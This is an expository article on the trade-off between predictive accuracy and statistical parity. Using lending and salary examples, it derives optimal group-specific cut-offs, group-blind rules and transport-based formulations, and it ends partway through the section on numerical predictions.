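# The trade-off between predictive accuracy and statistical parity, and how to estimate it

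## Accuracy, statistical parity and the curve between them

A predictive model satisfies statistical parity, also called demographic parity, when its predictions have the same distribution in every group being compared, such as men and women or older and younger applicants. For yes-or-no decisions, this means the same share of each group gets a yes. A model built only to predict well often violates statistical parity, and making it comply usually reduces its accuracy. Researchers describe this trade-off with a curve that shows the lowest error a model can reach for each permitted amount of disparity between the groups.

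### A lender's model

Supervised learning means fitting a model to past cases with known outcomes and then applying it to new ones. Take a lender with records of earlier borrowers. Each record holds some features X (income, education, size of the loan), the borrower's group A, and the outcome Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 otherwise. The score

η(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a)

is the probability of repayment for someone with features x in group a. Nobody observes η directly, so the lender works with an estimated score, which is a model's guess at it. A cut-off turns the score into a decision Ŷ: approve (1) or refuse (0).

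The error of the model is the share of wrong decisions, P(Ŷ ≠ Y), and accuracy is one minus that. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals count equally, the best cut-off is 1/2, because approving an applicant with a score of 0.7 is a mistake 30% of the time and refusing is a mistake 70% of the time. (A real lender loses more on a default than on a missed customer. The theory extends to unequal costs, but most published curves use plain error.)

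The selection rate of group a is r_a = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), and statistical parity requires r₁ = r₀. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical mortgage bank with 8,000 past applications, 6,000 from experienced workers and 2,000 from young ones. Among the experienced applicants, 2,000 repaid on time, as did 200 of the young ones, so the base rates (the shares with a good outcome) are 33.3% and 10%. A bank with perfect foresight would approve exactly the applicants who repaid on time. It would make no errors, but its selection rates would differ by 23.3 percentage points.

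The parity condition does not include the outcome Y. Bargh and colleagues count this as a practical strength, since an auditor can check parity without a trustworthy record of outcomes. It also means that satisfying parity is not evidence that a model is good. A lottery would be a poor way to decide who gets a loan, yet it satisfies parity, as Wei and Niethammer (2021) point out in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*. This is why researchers are interested in parity and error together.

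The criterion entered machine learning in 2009. Kamiran and Calders (2009), in *Classifying without discriminating*, changed some of the labels in a credit-approval dataset before training so that the model would not inherit the prejudice in the records. Later that year, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, posed the general problem of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. For yes-or-no predictions, this means equal selection rates. They wanted to address two kinds of faulty data, records of biased decisions and records pooled from sources that label cases differently. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, illustrate the second kind with a hospital survey. If the interviewer who covers Eindhoven diagnoses anxiety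 more readily than the others, a model will learn to predict anxiety more often for patients there. Making the predictions independent of region then corrects a fault in the data and has little to do with justice.

### Measuring the disparity

Exact parity is rare in practice, so one needs a number for the departure from it. The usual choice is the difference of selection rates,

D = r₁ − r₀, with the requirement |D| ≤ δ.

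Kamiran and Calders calculate the difference, D, for ten job applicants. Four of five men and two of five women got the job, so D = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. They justify the measure by pointing out that it is the numerator of the ordinary two-sample t statistic. The full statistic is used to test whether the groups differ, and its numerator is the size of the difference. They concede that similar arguments exist for a ratio or for measures from information theory. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) adds a further reason to use the difference, which is that it is linear in the decisions. One more approval in a group always changes D by the same amount, whoever the applicant is. Much of the theory of the curve depends on this linearity.

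Kamiran and Calders kept the sign of D, so a model that overshoots and favours the formerly disadvantaged group counts as less discriminatory than one at exact parity. Most later work takes the absolute value, and from here on δ is a bound on |D|.

The "four-fifths rule" in US employment practice uses the ratio of selection rates, min(r₀, r₁) / max(r₀, r₁), which equals 1 under parity. The ratio reveals large relative gaps even when few people are selected. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by only 0.01, but their ratio is 0.5, so an applicant from the worse-off group has half the chance of being selected. Rates of 81% and 80% have the same difference but a ratio of 0.99. Its drawback is that it depends on which decision one labels positive. Approval rates of 99% and 98% give a ratio of 0.99, while the corresponding refusal rates of 1% and 2% give 0.5, even though the difference is 0.01 in both cases.

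With several groups, or with predictions that fall into more than two classes, a common measure is the largest gap:

max over groups s, s′ and classes y of |P(Ŷ = y | A = s) − P(Ŷ = y | A = s′)|.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) use this form in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*. It prevents any group from being hidden in an average, but one very small group, whose selection rate nobody can estimate well, may determine the whole number.

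All of these measures look at decisions. But a lender may also set the interest rate by the score, or sell the score on to a bank that will choose its own cut-off. Some models predict a number, such as a salary, and make no decision at all. Parity then concerns the whole distribution of predictions. Write F_a(u) for the share of group a with a prediction of at most u, and P_a(B) for the share with a prediction in the set B. Three distances are in common use:

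- Kolmogorov–Smirnov: max over u of |F₁(u) − F₀(u)|
- total variation: max over sets B of |P₁(B) − P₀(B)|
- Wasserstein (of order 1): ∫ |F₁(u) − F₀(u)| du

A lender's decisions can satisfy parity at one cut-off and violate it at others. For example, half the applicants in group 0 have a score of 0.45 and half have 0.55. In group 1, half have 0.10 and half have 0.90. At a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves half of each group, so parity holds. At 0.6, it approves nobody in group 0 and half of group 1. At 0.3, it approves everybody in group 0 and still half of group 1, so the gap reverses.

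| Measure | Value in this case |
|---|---|
| Difference of selection rates at cut-off 0.5 | 0 |
| Difference of average scores | 0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.5 |
| Total variation distance | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.35 |

*Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) calls equality of the whole distributions "strong" parity and equality of the averages "weak" parity. The case above satisfies weak parity but is far from satisfying strong parity.

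The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the selection-rate gap at the cut-off where it is largest, so it suits a score whose future cut-off is unknown. Total variation is the largest gap under any rule that someone might apply to the score, including unusual ones such as sending a middle band to manual review. If everyone in one group scores 0.500 and everyone in the other scores 0.501, both distances take their maximum value of 1, while the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001. For scores between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance equals the selection-rate gap averaged over all cut-offs, or equivalently the average distance by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. It is therefore the natural choice for prices and salaries, where the size of a difference matters. It is also mathematically convenient because it connects the search for the best model under parity to the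 well-developed theory of optimal transport; Zeng and colleagues list several works from 2020 onwards that use this approach. For yes-or-no predictions, all three distances equal |r₁ − r₀|, so the plain difference is sufficient.

### The trade-off function and the frontier

Let R(f) be the error of a model f and D(f) its difference of selection rates. The trade-off function is

T(δ) = inf { R(f) : |D(f)| ≤ δ },

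the lowest error that any permitted model can reach with disparity at most δ. (The infimum covers cases where models come arbitrarily close to a value without attaining it.)

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both error and disparity and strictly better on one of them. Suppose model A has error 0.18 and disparity 0.20, model B has 0.20 and 0.10, and model C has 0.21 and 0.12. B dominates C, so there is no reason to use C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so choosing between them requires a judgement about how much disparity matters. The frontier, or Pareto frontier, consists of the error and disparity pairs of the models that no other model dominates.

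T never rises as δ grows, since a looser limit only adds models to choose from. Once δ reaches the disparity of the most accurate model, T is constant, and the frontier ends there. Zeng and colleagues prove that T is convex between zero and that point, so each further equal reduction in disparity raises error by at least as much as the one before. To see why, suppose one model has error 0.20 and disparity 0.05, another has error 0.16 and disparity 0.15, and both favour the same group. A lender who flips a coin for each applicant to choose between them gets error 0.18 and disparity 0.10. So T(0.10) is at most 0.18, and the curve cannot rise above the straight line between any two points that models can achieve.

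Published curves differ in orientation. Wang and colleagues plot the highest accuracy for each level of disparity. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, instead look for the smallest disparity at each level of accuracy. Both describe the same frontier, with the axes swapped.

### Why there is a trade-off, and when there is none

The mortgage bank with perfect foresight can move a group's selection rate away from its base rate only by making wrong decisions. To raise the approval rate of young applicants from 10% to 33.3%, it must approve about 467 people who will not repay, which is an error rate of 5.8% across all 8,000 applicants. Cutting the approval rate of experienced applicants to 10% would take 1,400 wrong refusals, so the bank makes fewer errors by adjusting the smaller group. The curve is then a straight line, T(δ) = 0.25 × (0.233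 − δ), where 0.25 is the smaller group's share of all applicants. Kamiran and Calders proved the general form of this result. They also covered the case where the bank must keep its total number of approvals fixed, so each wrong approval requires a wrong refusal. In this example, that raises the error at exact parity to 8.75%.

Real lenders have uncertain scores, which changes the shape of the curve. Reversing the decision on an applicant with a score of 0.49 adds only 0.02 to the expected number of errors, because the original decision was close to a guess. A lender can therefore start with the borderline cases, so the curve is shallow at first and then steepens. Kamiran and Calders found on US census data, with three types of classifier, that using scores to choose which decisions to change reduced accuracy much less than choosing at random.

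For yes-or-no decisions, the trade-off comes from a difference between groups in the share of people whose score exceeds 1/2. If that difference is at most δ, the most accurate model already satisfies parity to within δ, so no accuracy is lost. Base rates alone do not determine whether there is a trade-off. Suppose one group repays 95% of the time and the other 85%, and every applicant has a score above 1/2. The most accurate model approves everyone, so the disparity is zero despite the unequal base rates.

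Exact parity can also reduce accuracy when the groups have the same base rate. Suppose two groups of equal size both have a base rate of 40%. Everyone in the first group has a score of 0.4, while half of the second group have 0.2 and half have 0.6. The most accurate model approves nobody in the first group and half of the second, with an overall error of 0.35. Exact parity raises the error to at least 0.40. This trade-off arises because the features carry more information about the second group than about the first.

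Score distributions differ more in some datasets than in others, so Taufiq and colleagues argue against using a single disparity limit, such as 10%, for every dataset. They imagine one set of crime records in which rates are the same for all racial groups and another in which historical circumstances have produced a much higher rate in one group. Making predictions racially neutral reduces accuracy more on the second set.

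### Three curves under one name

"The fairness–accuracy trade-off" can refer to three different curves, and many disagreements about the cost of parity come from mixing them up.

The *data limit* is the frontier over all conceivable models. It assumes unlimited data and computing power, so it depends only on the joint distribution of features, group and outcome. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) makes the same point for a broader family of decision problems, where the frontier's location depends on the population, the utilities and the fairness measure, not on the algorithm's technical design. A better training method cannot move the data limit, though a new and informative feature can. A group-blind model, which may not use group membership when it predicts, has less information than a group-aware one, so its data limit is never lower and often higher.

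The *model-class frontier* covers only models of one kind, such as neural networks of a given design. Taufiq and colleagues target this curve, and so does *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026). It can never beat the data limit. The coin-toss argument fails for a fixed network architecture, because a mixture of two permitted models is not itself permitted, so the frontier may not be convex. Wei and Niethammer warn that this may well be the case for neural networks, and that the most common training method, which minimizes a weighted sum of error and unfairness, then misses parts of the frontier.

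The *empirical curve*, which people plot in practice, shows the error and disparity of trained models on a finite sample. It differs from the model-class frontier partly because training may not find the best model in the class and the training sample is finite. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, show that estimating each group's cut-off from the training sample can add further error. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income from census records, they set the disparity limit to zero and measured an average disparity of 0.008.

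The test sample is also finite. Taufiq and colleagues evaluated the same model on two test samples from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending among US defendants, and got two visibly different curves. For accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, one looked clearly worse than the other. Someone who thought the curves came from two competing methods would have preferred one because of noise. An empirical point can even fall below the data limit by chance, although no model can truly beat that limit.

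The distance between the curves can help developers decide whether to improve the method or the data. Wang and colleagues attribute the data limit to the data itself and a trained model's shortfall from it to the developers' choices. A large shortfall is a reason to look for a better method. If the shortfall is small and the limit itself is bad, they would rather improve the data, for instance by filling in values that are missing more often for one group. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, likewise estimate the data limit as a benchmark for trained models.

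The disparity axis also needs checking, because many published curves use equalized odds instead of statistical parity. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. In lending, this means that among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan, and likewise among people who would not. A model can satisfy this and still have very unequal selection rates. Bargh and colleagues show that equalized odds and statistical parity hold together only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is random. In their mortgage example, a random classifier approves 30% of every category of applicant, whether or not they will repay.

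## The best possible curve for yes-or-no predictions

A lender who knew every applicant's true score η could reach the data limit by giving each group its own cut-off and moving the two cut-offs apart until the selection rates differ by no more than δ. A single number, the threshold shift t, sets both cut-offs and equals the steepness of the curve at that point.

Researchers arrived at this result in stages. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied the detention of defendants before trial and proved that under exact parity the best rule detains everyone whose risk exceeds a cut-off for their group. Parity forces a judge to detain the same share of every group, and whatever that share is, it is best to detain the highest-risk people in each group. This argument doesn't specify the cut-offs. In *The cost of fairness in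 binary classification*, Menon and Williamson (2018) derived cut-off rules by relating fairness measures to errors with unequal costs, and their analysis also covers approximate parity. Zeng and colleagues then tied the cut-offs explicitly to the disparity limit δ.

### Error and disparity as sums over applicants

Write f(x, a) for the probability that the lender approves an applicant with features x in group a. An ordinary rule uses only the values 0 and 1, while a value in between means a lottery. Refusing an applicant with score η produces η expected errors and approving produces 1 − η, so a switch from refusal to approval changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2η. Over all applicants, the error is therefore

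R(f) = E[η] + E[f · (1 − 2η)].

The first term is the error of a lender who refuses everybody, and the second adds up the changes that come from approvals. The difference of selection rates is a sum of the same kind:

D(f) = E[f · w], with w = (2a − 1)/p_a,

where p_a is group a's share of all applicants. The factor 2a − 1 equals +1 in group 1 and −1 in group 0. Dividing by p_a accounts for the size of the group. If 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to group 0, one more approval there raises the group's selection rate by a full percentage point, whereas one more approval in group 1 raises that group's rate by only 0.11 points.

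Both quantities are linear in f, which makes the problem similar to one that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved in 1933. They wanted the statistical test that detects a real effect as often as possible without exceeding a fixed rate of false alarms. Their solution is to declare an effect when an observation's contribution to detection exceeds a constant times its contribution to false alarms. For the lender, an approval contributes 2η − 1 to accuracy and w to the disparity, so the best rule should approve an applicant when 2η − 1 exceeds t · w, for some constant t.

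### The threshold rule and its proof

Label the groups so that group 1 has the higher selection rate when the lender uses a cut-off of 1/2 for everybody. If the gap is at most δ, the lender can keep that rule, since no rule has a lower error. Otherwise, imagine that the lender pays a price t ≥ 0 for each unit of disparity and wants to minimize the total

R(f) + t · D(f) = E[η] + E[f · (1 − 2η + t · w)].

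There is no longer a limit that links one applicant's decision to another's, so the lender can take each case separately and approve whenever the expression in the inner brackets is negative. That happens when

η > 1/2 + (2a − 1)t / (2p_a).

The cut-off is 1/2 + t/(2p₁) in group 1 and 1/2 − t/(2p₀) in group 0. As t grows, group 1's selection rate falls and group 0's rises, so the gap narrows. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the gap narrows without jumps and equals δ at some value of t. We call the rule with that value f_t.

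To show that f_t is the best rule, take any other rule g with a disparity of at most δ. Since f_t minimizes the total with the price included,

R(g) + t · D(g) ≥ R(f_t) + t · δ.

Rearranging gives R(g) ≥ R(f_t) + t · (δ − D(g)), and the last term cannot be negative, so g has at least as many errors as f_t. The proof makes no assumption about the form of g, which could be a neural network, a committee or a lottery.

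In the February 2024 text of Zeng and colleagues, the corollary on statistical parity omits the 2 in the formula's denominator, which is a misprint. The general theorem behind the corollary includes the 2, and so do an earlier version by Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness*, and the two-group case in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021).

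The smaller group's cut-off moves further from 1/2. With shares of 90% for group 1 and 10% for group 0, t = 0.02 puts their cut-offs at 0.511 and 0.4 respectively. Changing a small group's selection rate requires few changed decisions, so the lender can move that group's cut-off further.

The rule treats people with the same score differently depending on their group. In that example, the lender approves an applicant with a score of 0.45 from group 0 and refuses one with 0.505 from group 1. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that a uniform cut-off holds everyone to the same standard, which is a common understanding of equality. They describe the choice between the two rules as a tension and do not claim to resolve it mathematically.

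### Why the curve is convex and its slope is −t

The inequality in the proof also gives the shape of the curve. Apply it to rules that satisfy some other limit δ′, and it becomes

T(δ′) ≥ T(δ) − t · (δ′ − δ).

The right-hand side is a straight line through the point (δ, T(δ)) with slope −t, and the curve never goes below it. A curve that has such a line at every point is convex. If the scores are spread continuously, the line is the tangent, so the slope of T is −t. The coin-toss argument also proves convexity, but it doesn't give the slope.

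Counting errors at the cut-offs also gives the slope. A borderline applicant in group 1 has a score of 1/2 + t/(2p₁), so refusing this person adds t/p₁ expected errors. To lower the group's selection rate by one percentage point, the lender must refuse 0.01 · p₁ of all applicants, which raises the error by 0.01 · t. In group 0, approving a borderline applicant adds t/p₀ expected errors, so raising the selection rate by one point also raises the error by 0.01 · t. If the two increases differed, the lender could make fewer errors by making more of the adjustment in the group with the smaller increase.

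For a lender at a point with t = 0.1, then, tightening the limit by one percentage point costs about 0.1 points of accuracy. How quickly t grows from there depends on how many applicants have scores near the cut-offs. Let g_a be the density of group a's scores at its cut-off. Narrowing the gap by a small amount ε raises t by about ε/k, where

k = g₁/(2p₁) + g₀/(2p₀).

When many applicants are borderline, k is large and the curve stays shallow for longer. If there are few, the lender soon has to reverse decisions about people whose scores are far from 1/2.

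The steepness also has an upper limit. When t reaches the smaller group's share of applicants, that group's cut-off reaches 0 or 1, so the lender approves or refuses the whole group and the gap has closed. Moving from the most accurate rule to the most accurate rule with no disparity therefore raises error by at most the smaller group's share times the original gap. If a group makes up 5% of applicants and the gap is 20 points, exact parity raises overall error by at most one point. This can hide a large effect within the group, because one point of error across all applicants equals 20 points among 5% of them.

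### A loan example

Take two groups of equal size. Scores in group 1 are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, and scores in group 0 between 0 and 0.8, so the base rates are 60% and 40%. With a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone, the lender approves 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0. The expected error rate is 28.75% in each group.

Both shares are 1/2, so the cut-offs are 0.5 + t and 0.5 − t. Every 0.01 of shift changes the decision for 1.25% of each group, and the disparity is 0.25 − 2.5t. To satisfy a limit δ, the lender needs t = 0.4 × (0.25 − δ). The changed decisions raise the error by 1.25t², and substituting for t gives

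T(δ) = 0.2875 + 0.2 × (0.25 − δ)², for δ between 0 and 0.25.

The derivative is −0.4 × (0.25 − δ), which is −t.

| Disparity limit δ | Shift t | Cut-offs (group 1, group 0) | Selection rates | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 28.75% |
| 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.55, 0.45 | 56.25%, 43.75% | 29.06% |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.58, 0.42 | 52.5%, 47.5% | 29.55% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60, 0.40 | 50%, 50% | 30.00% |

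Exact parity lowers accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, and halving the disparity lowers it by only a quarter as much. At exact parity, the lender changes 125 decisions per 1,000 applicants but makes only 12.5 more errors, because the people affected have scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

Other pairs of cut-offs also satisfy parity, as long as they are 0.2 apart, group 1 has the higher one, and each lies within its group's range of scores. A lender who wants nobody in group 1 to lose a loan can keep that group's cut-off at 0.5 and lower group 0's to 0.3. Both groups then have a selection rate of 62.5%, and the error rises by 2.5 points to 31.25%, twice the minimum increase needed for parity. Raising group 1's cut-off to 0.7 and leaving group 0's at 0.5 increases the error by the same amount. Zeng and colleagues show a similar comparison in a plot of an optimal fair rule and a fair rule that makes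 more errors.

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) proves that a limit on the ratio of selection rates also leads to group cut-offs, though different ones. In the loan example, the ratio starts at 0.6. The most accurate way to satisfy the four-fifths rule is to use cut-offs of about 0.549 and 0.439, which raise the error by 0.38 points, less than a third of the increase under exact parity.

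The best cut-offs change if wrong approvals and wrong refusals have different costs. Zeng and colleagues give a wrong approval the weight c and a wrong refusal the weight 1 − c. Without a disparity limit, the most profitable cut-off is c. Under a limit, the best rule approves when η exceeds c + (2a − 1)t/p_a. (The earlier formula's extra factor of 2 disappears because at c = 1/2 the weighted cost is half the error.) A lender with c = 0.7 would start with a cut-off of 0.7 for everybody and reach exact parity with cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.6, approving 25% of each group.

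### The group-blind frontier

A group-blind lender may still be able to use group membership while developing the rule, but the decision itself can depend only on the features x. An approval then adds

w(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x)/p₁ − P(A = 0 | X = x)/p₀

to the disparity on average. Error and disparity are still linear in the decisions, so the same proof applies. Zeng and colleagues show that the best group-blind rule approves when

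P(Y = 1 | X = x) > 1/2 + (t/2) · w(x).

The cut-off is now higher for people whose features are more common in group 1 and lower for people whose features are more common in group 0. Menon and Williamson call this an instance-dependent threshold, and they relate the size of the trade-off to how closely the probability of a good outcome is aligned with the probability of belonging to a group. If the features contain no information about the group, w(x) is zero for everyone and every group-blind rule satisfies parity.

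Suppose the lender in the loan example sees only the score. Applicants with scores between 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely to come from either group, so changing decisions there doesn't affect the disparity. A single cut-off anywhere in this range leaves the disparity at 25 points. Everyone above 0.8 belongs to group 1 and everyone below 0.2 belongs to group 0, so to reduce the disparity, the lender has to refuse some of the safest applicants or approve some of the riskiest.

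The formula gives the cheapest way to do this. For t up to 0.3, no decisions change. Beyond that, the lender refuses applicants with scores between 0.8 and 0.5 + t and approves those between 0.5 − t and 0.2. Parity holds at t = 0.4. The lender then refuses people with scores from 0.8 to 0.9 and approves people with scores from 0.1 to 0.2, while everyone else gets the same decision as before. The lowest error for a group-blind rule is

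0.2875 + 0.3 × (0.25 − δ) + 0.2 × (0.25 − δ)².

| Disparity limit δ | Lowest error, group-aware | Lowest error, group-blind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 28.75% | 28.75% |
| 0.125 | 29.06% | 32.81% |
| 0 | 30.00% | 37.50% |

Exact parity now lowers accuracy by 8.75 points instead of 1.25. Even the first step toward parity now noticeably lowers accuracy, because every change adds at least 0.6 expected errors. Halving the disparity causes 46% of the accuracy loss of exact parity, compared with 25% for the group-aware lender.

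The group-blind rule also reverses the order of applicants within each group. In group 0, a person with a score of 0.15 gets a loan and a person with 0.45 does not. Lipton and colleagues regard this as a serious defect of methods that use group membership in training but not in prediction. In their simulation of 2,000 job candidates, past hiring depended only on work experience. Men had more experience on average, and women tended to have longer hair. The group-blind method came close to parity by favouring long hair, so it helped some long-haired men and rejected some short-haired women who would otherwise have been hired.

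Lipton and colleagues also prove that, for the same pair of selection rates, a group-blind rule is never more accurate than the best group-aware rule, and is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions. That can happen when the other features completely determine the group. In the loan example, adding a feature that identified the group would reduce the accuracy lost to parity from 8.75 points to 1.25, even if the feature had nothing to do with repayment. Lipton and colleagues warn that developers who are banned from using group membership directly therefore have an incentive to use it indirectly, by adding features that predict it.

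Later theory supports their suspicion that such rules work by guessing the group. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) reports that Gaucher and colleagues proved this for yes-or-no decisions in 2023 by showing that the best cut-off depends on the probabilities of belonging to the different groups. Divol and Gaucher obtain a similar result for numerical predictions. They still consider the group-blind problem important in practice, since the law may forbid using the attribute, or nobody may have recorded it.

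### Perfectly predictable outcomes

In the loan example, parity is cheap for a group-aware lender because many applicants have uncertain outcomes. The opposite extreme is a lender who knows exactly who will repay. Zhao and Gordon analysed this case for two groups, and Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, extended it. Every score is 0 or 1, so every changed decision adds one full error. If b_a is the base rate of group a and q is the common selection rate, the lowest error under exact parity is

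min over q of p₁|b₁ − q| + p₀|b₀ − q|.

With equal groups and base rates of 60% and 40%, any q between 40% and 60% gives an error of 10%. For two groups, the whole curve is a straight line, like the one for the mortgage bank with perfect foresight:

T(δ) = min(p₀, p₁) × (|b₁ − b₀| − δ),

until it reaches zero. Here that is 0.5 × (0.2 − δ), so halving the disparity saves exactly half the cost. The steepness is at the ceiling derived above, the smaller group's share.

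The base rates here are the same as in the loan example, but exact parity reduces accuracy by eight times as much. Better information does not always increase this loss, as the example of a third lender shows. This lender knows only which group an applicant belongs to, and so gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.6 and everyone in group 0 a score of 0.4. The most accurate rule therefore approves all of group 1 and none of group 0.

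| What the lender knows | Lowest error | Disparity at that error | Error at exact parity | Cost of exact parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | 40% | 100 points | 50% | 10 points |
| Group and the scores in the loan example | 28.75% | 25 points | 30% | 1.25 points |
| The outcome itself | 0% | 20 points | 10% | 10 points |

Additional information can lower the curve but cannot raise it, because a lender is free to ignore it. The extra error that parity requires is the difference in error between two points on the curve, and additional information can increase or decrease it. A large difference may therefore occur with very good predictions or very poor ones, and one needs the error levels to tell which.

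Zhao and Gordon concluded that when outcomes are perfectly predictable, there is no trade-off if and only if the groups have equal base rates. Xian and colleagues point out that equal base rates are not enough to eliminate the trade-off when outcomes are uncertain, as in the earlier example of two groups that each have a base rate of 40%.

### Several groups and several classes

With more than two groups and yes-or-no decisions, the best rule under exact parity still has one cut-off per group. Zeng and colleagues show that the cut-offs have the form 1/2 + t_a/(2p_a), where the numbers t_a add up to zero and make all the selection rates equal. They add up to zero because the lender also chooses the common selection rate. Raising that rate by a small ε changes group a's contribution to the overall error by −t_a · ε, and at the best rate these changes cancel out.

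Suppose a third group of the same size joins the loan example, with scores spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. The cut-offs for exact parity are 0.6 and 0.4 for the original groups and 0.5 for the new one, and half of each group gets a loan. Parity doesn't change the new group's decisions, so the loss of accuracy across all applicants falls from 1.25 percentage points to 0.83.

Decisions with more than two classes need a different approach, since a single cut-off cannot divide applicants among, say, refusal, a small loan and a large loan. Xian and colleagues treat the problem as one of transport. With K classes, an applicant's score is a list of K probabilities that add up to one. Represent a decision for class y by a list e_y, with a 1 in position y and 0 elsewhere. If the score is s, the chance that the decision is wrong is 1 − s_y, and this equals half the distance between the two lists:

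1 − s_y = ½ · Σ_j |s_j − (e_y)_j|.

The error is therefore half the average distance from scores to decisions. Suppose the lender has fixed the shares q_a of group a that will receive each class. The lender then has to match scores to classes so that the average distance is as small as possible. This is an optimal transport problem, and the minimum average distance is the Wasserstein distance W₁ between the group's score distribution ν_a and q_a.

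It remains to choose the shares, and the theorem of Xian and colleagues combines the two steps:

T(δ) = min over q₁, …, q_m of Σ_a (p_a/2) · W₁(ν_a, q_a),

where m is the number of groups and no class may have shares that differ by more than δ between any two groups. Under exact parity, all the q_a are the same distribution q. The best q is a kind of average of the groups' score distributions, the one with the smallest weighted total distance to them. Mathematicians call this a barycenter. In this problem it has to consist of definite decisions, so it puts weight only on the lists e_y.

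In the loan example, which has two classes, half the distance between score and decision is η for a refusal and 1 − η for an approval. The best common q has a 50% approval rate, and the transport with the smallest average distance assigns approval to the higher-scoring half of each group. Half that average distance is 0.30 in each group, which matches the 30% error from the cut-off formula.

As an example with three classes, suppose a lender can predict perfectly whether refusal, a small loan or a large loan is right for each applicant. The correct shares are 20%, 30% and 50% in one group and 50%, 30% and 20% in another group of equal size. The lender can satisfy exact parity by giving both groups the first group's shares. It then makes the wrong decision for 30% of the second group, or 15% of all applicants, and no other common distribution gives fewer errors.

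The theorem also leads to a practical rule in which the lender, within each group, adds a fixed bonus or penalty to the probability of each class and chooses the class with the highest total. The adjustments must produce the shares q_a. With two classes, this is the same as shifting the cut-off. Xian and colleagues use the transport plan in this way to modify an existing model's output, using estimated scores in place of the true ones.

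### When the lender needs a lottery

Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that the scores have a positive density over the whole range from 0 to 1. No noticeable share of people then has the same score, so the best rule is unique and involves no chance. But real features are often coarse. If a lender records only a few income bands and types of employment, hundreds of applicants may share a score, and the cut-off may fall on it. Approving all of them could overshoot the limit, while refusing all of them leaves too large a gap. The optimal rule then approves a fraction of them at random.

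The earlier example of two equal groups with the same base rate shows how much this can matter. Everyone in one group has a score of 0.4, and the other group is split evenly between 0.2 and 0.6. The most accurate rule has an error of 35% and a disparity of 0.5. Suppose the limit on disparity is 0.25. Without a lottery, a lender using only score and group must approve everybody or nobody to comply, and approving nobody is better, with an error of 40%. With a lottery, the lender can approve everyone with a score of 0.6 and a random quarter of those with 0.4. The disparity is then 0.25 and the error is 37.5%. Here t = 0.1, and the cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4 are the two scores where ties occur.

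Perfectly predictable outcomes are an extreme case, since every applicant has a score of 0 or 1. To reach a selection rate between the two base rates, the lender has to choose among people with the same score. Any characteristic unrelated to the outcome, such as the last digits of an application number, can replace a random draw. With more than two classes, ties can also arise between classes, and the theorem of Xian and colleagues allows for lotteries throughout.

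Lotteries don't improve accuracy for a group-aware lender when scores are continuous. Corbett-Davies and colleagues observe that smoothing any score distribution, however slightly, gives it a density. But analysts sometimes create ties deliberately to make the calculation easier. *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the feature space into a finite number of cells and treats everyone in a cell as identical. The unknowns are the approval probabilities, one for each cell under a group-blind rule and one for each combination of cell and group under a group-aware rule. Because error and disparity are linear in these probabilities, standard linear programming software can find the lowest error for each value of δ.

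## The best possible curve for numerical predictions

To satisfy statistical parity, an employer that predicts salaries has to change the predictions themselves until they have the same distribution in every group, because it has no cut-off to move. If squared error is the measure of accuracy, the best way to do this is to compare people by their rank within their own group.

Let f*(x, a) be the average salary of people with features x in group a. This prediction has the lowest squared error, and any other prediction f satisfies

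E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − f*)²] + E[(f − f*)²].

The first term is noise. People with the same features and group still earn different salaries, and no model can predict these differences. The second term is the excess squared error, which we write as C(f), and only this term depends on the model. As with the lender, we assume for now that the employer knows f* and may use group membership.

### Averaging the groups rank by rank

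Let Q_a(u) be the quantile function of group a, the value that a share u of the group's predictions do not exceed. Q_a(0.5), for example, is the group's median. For two groups with prediction distributions ν₁ and ν₀, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is

W₂²(ν₁, ν₀) = ∫₀¹ (Q₁(u) − Q₀(u))² du.

It compares median with median, 90th percentile with 90th percentile and so on, and averages the squared differences.

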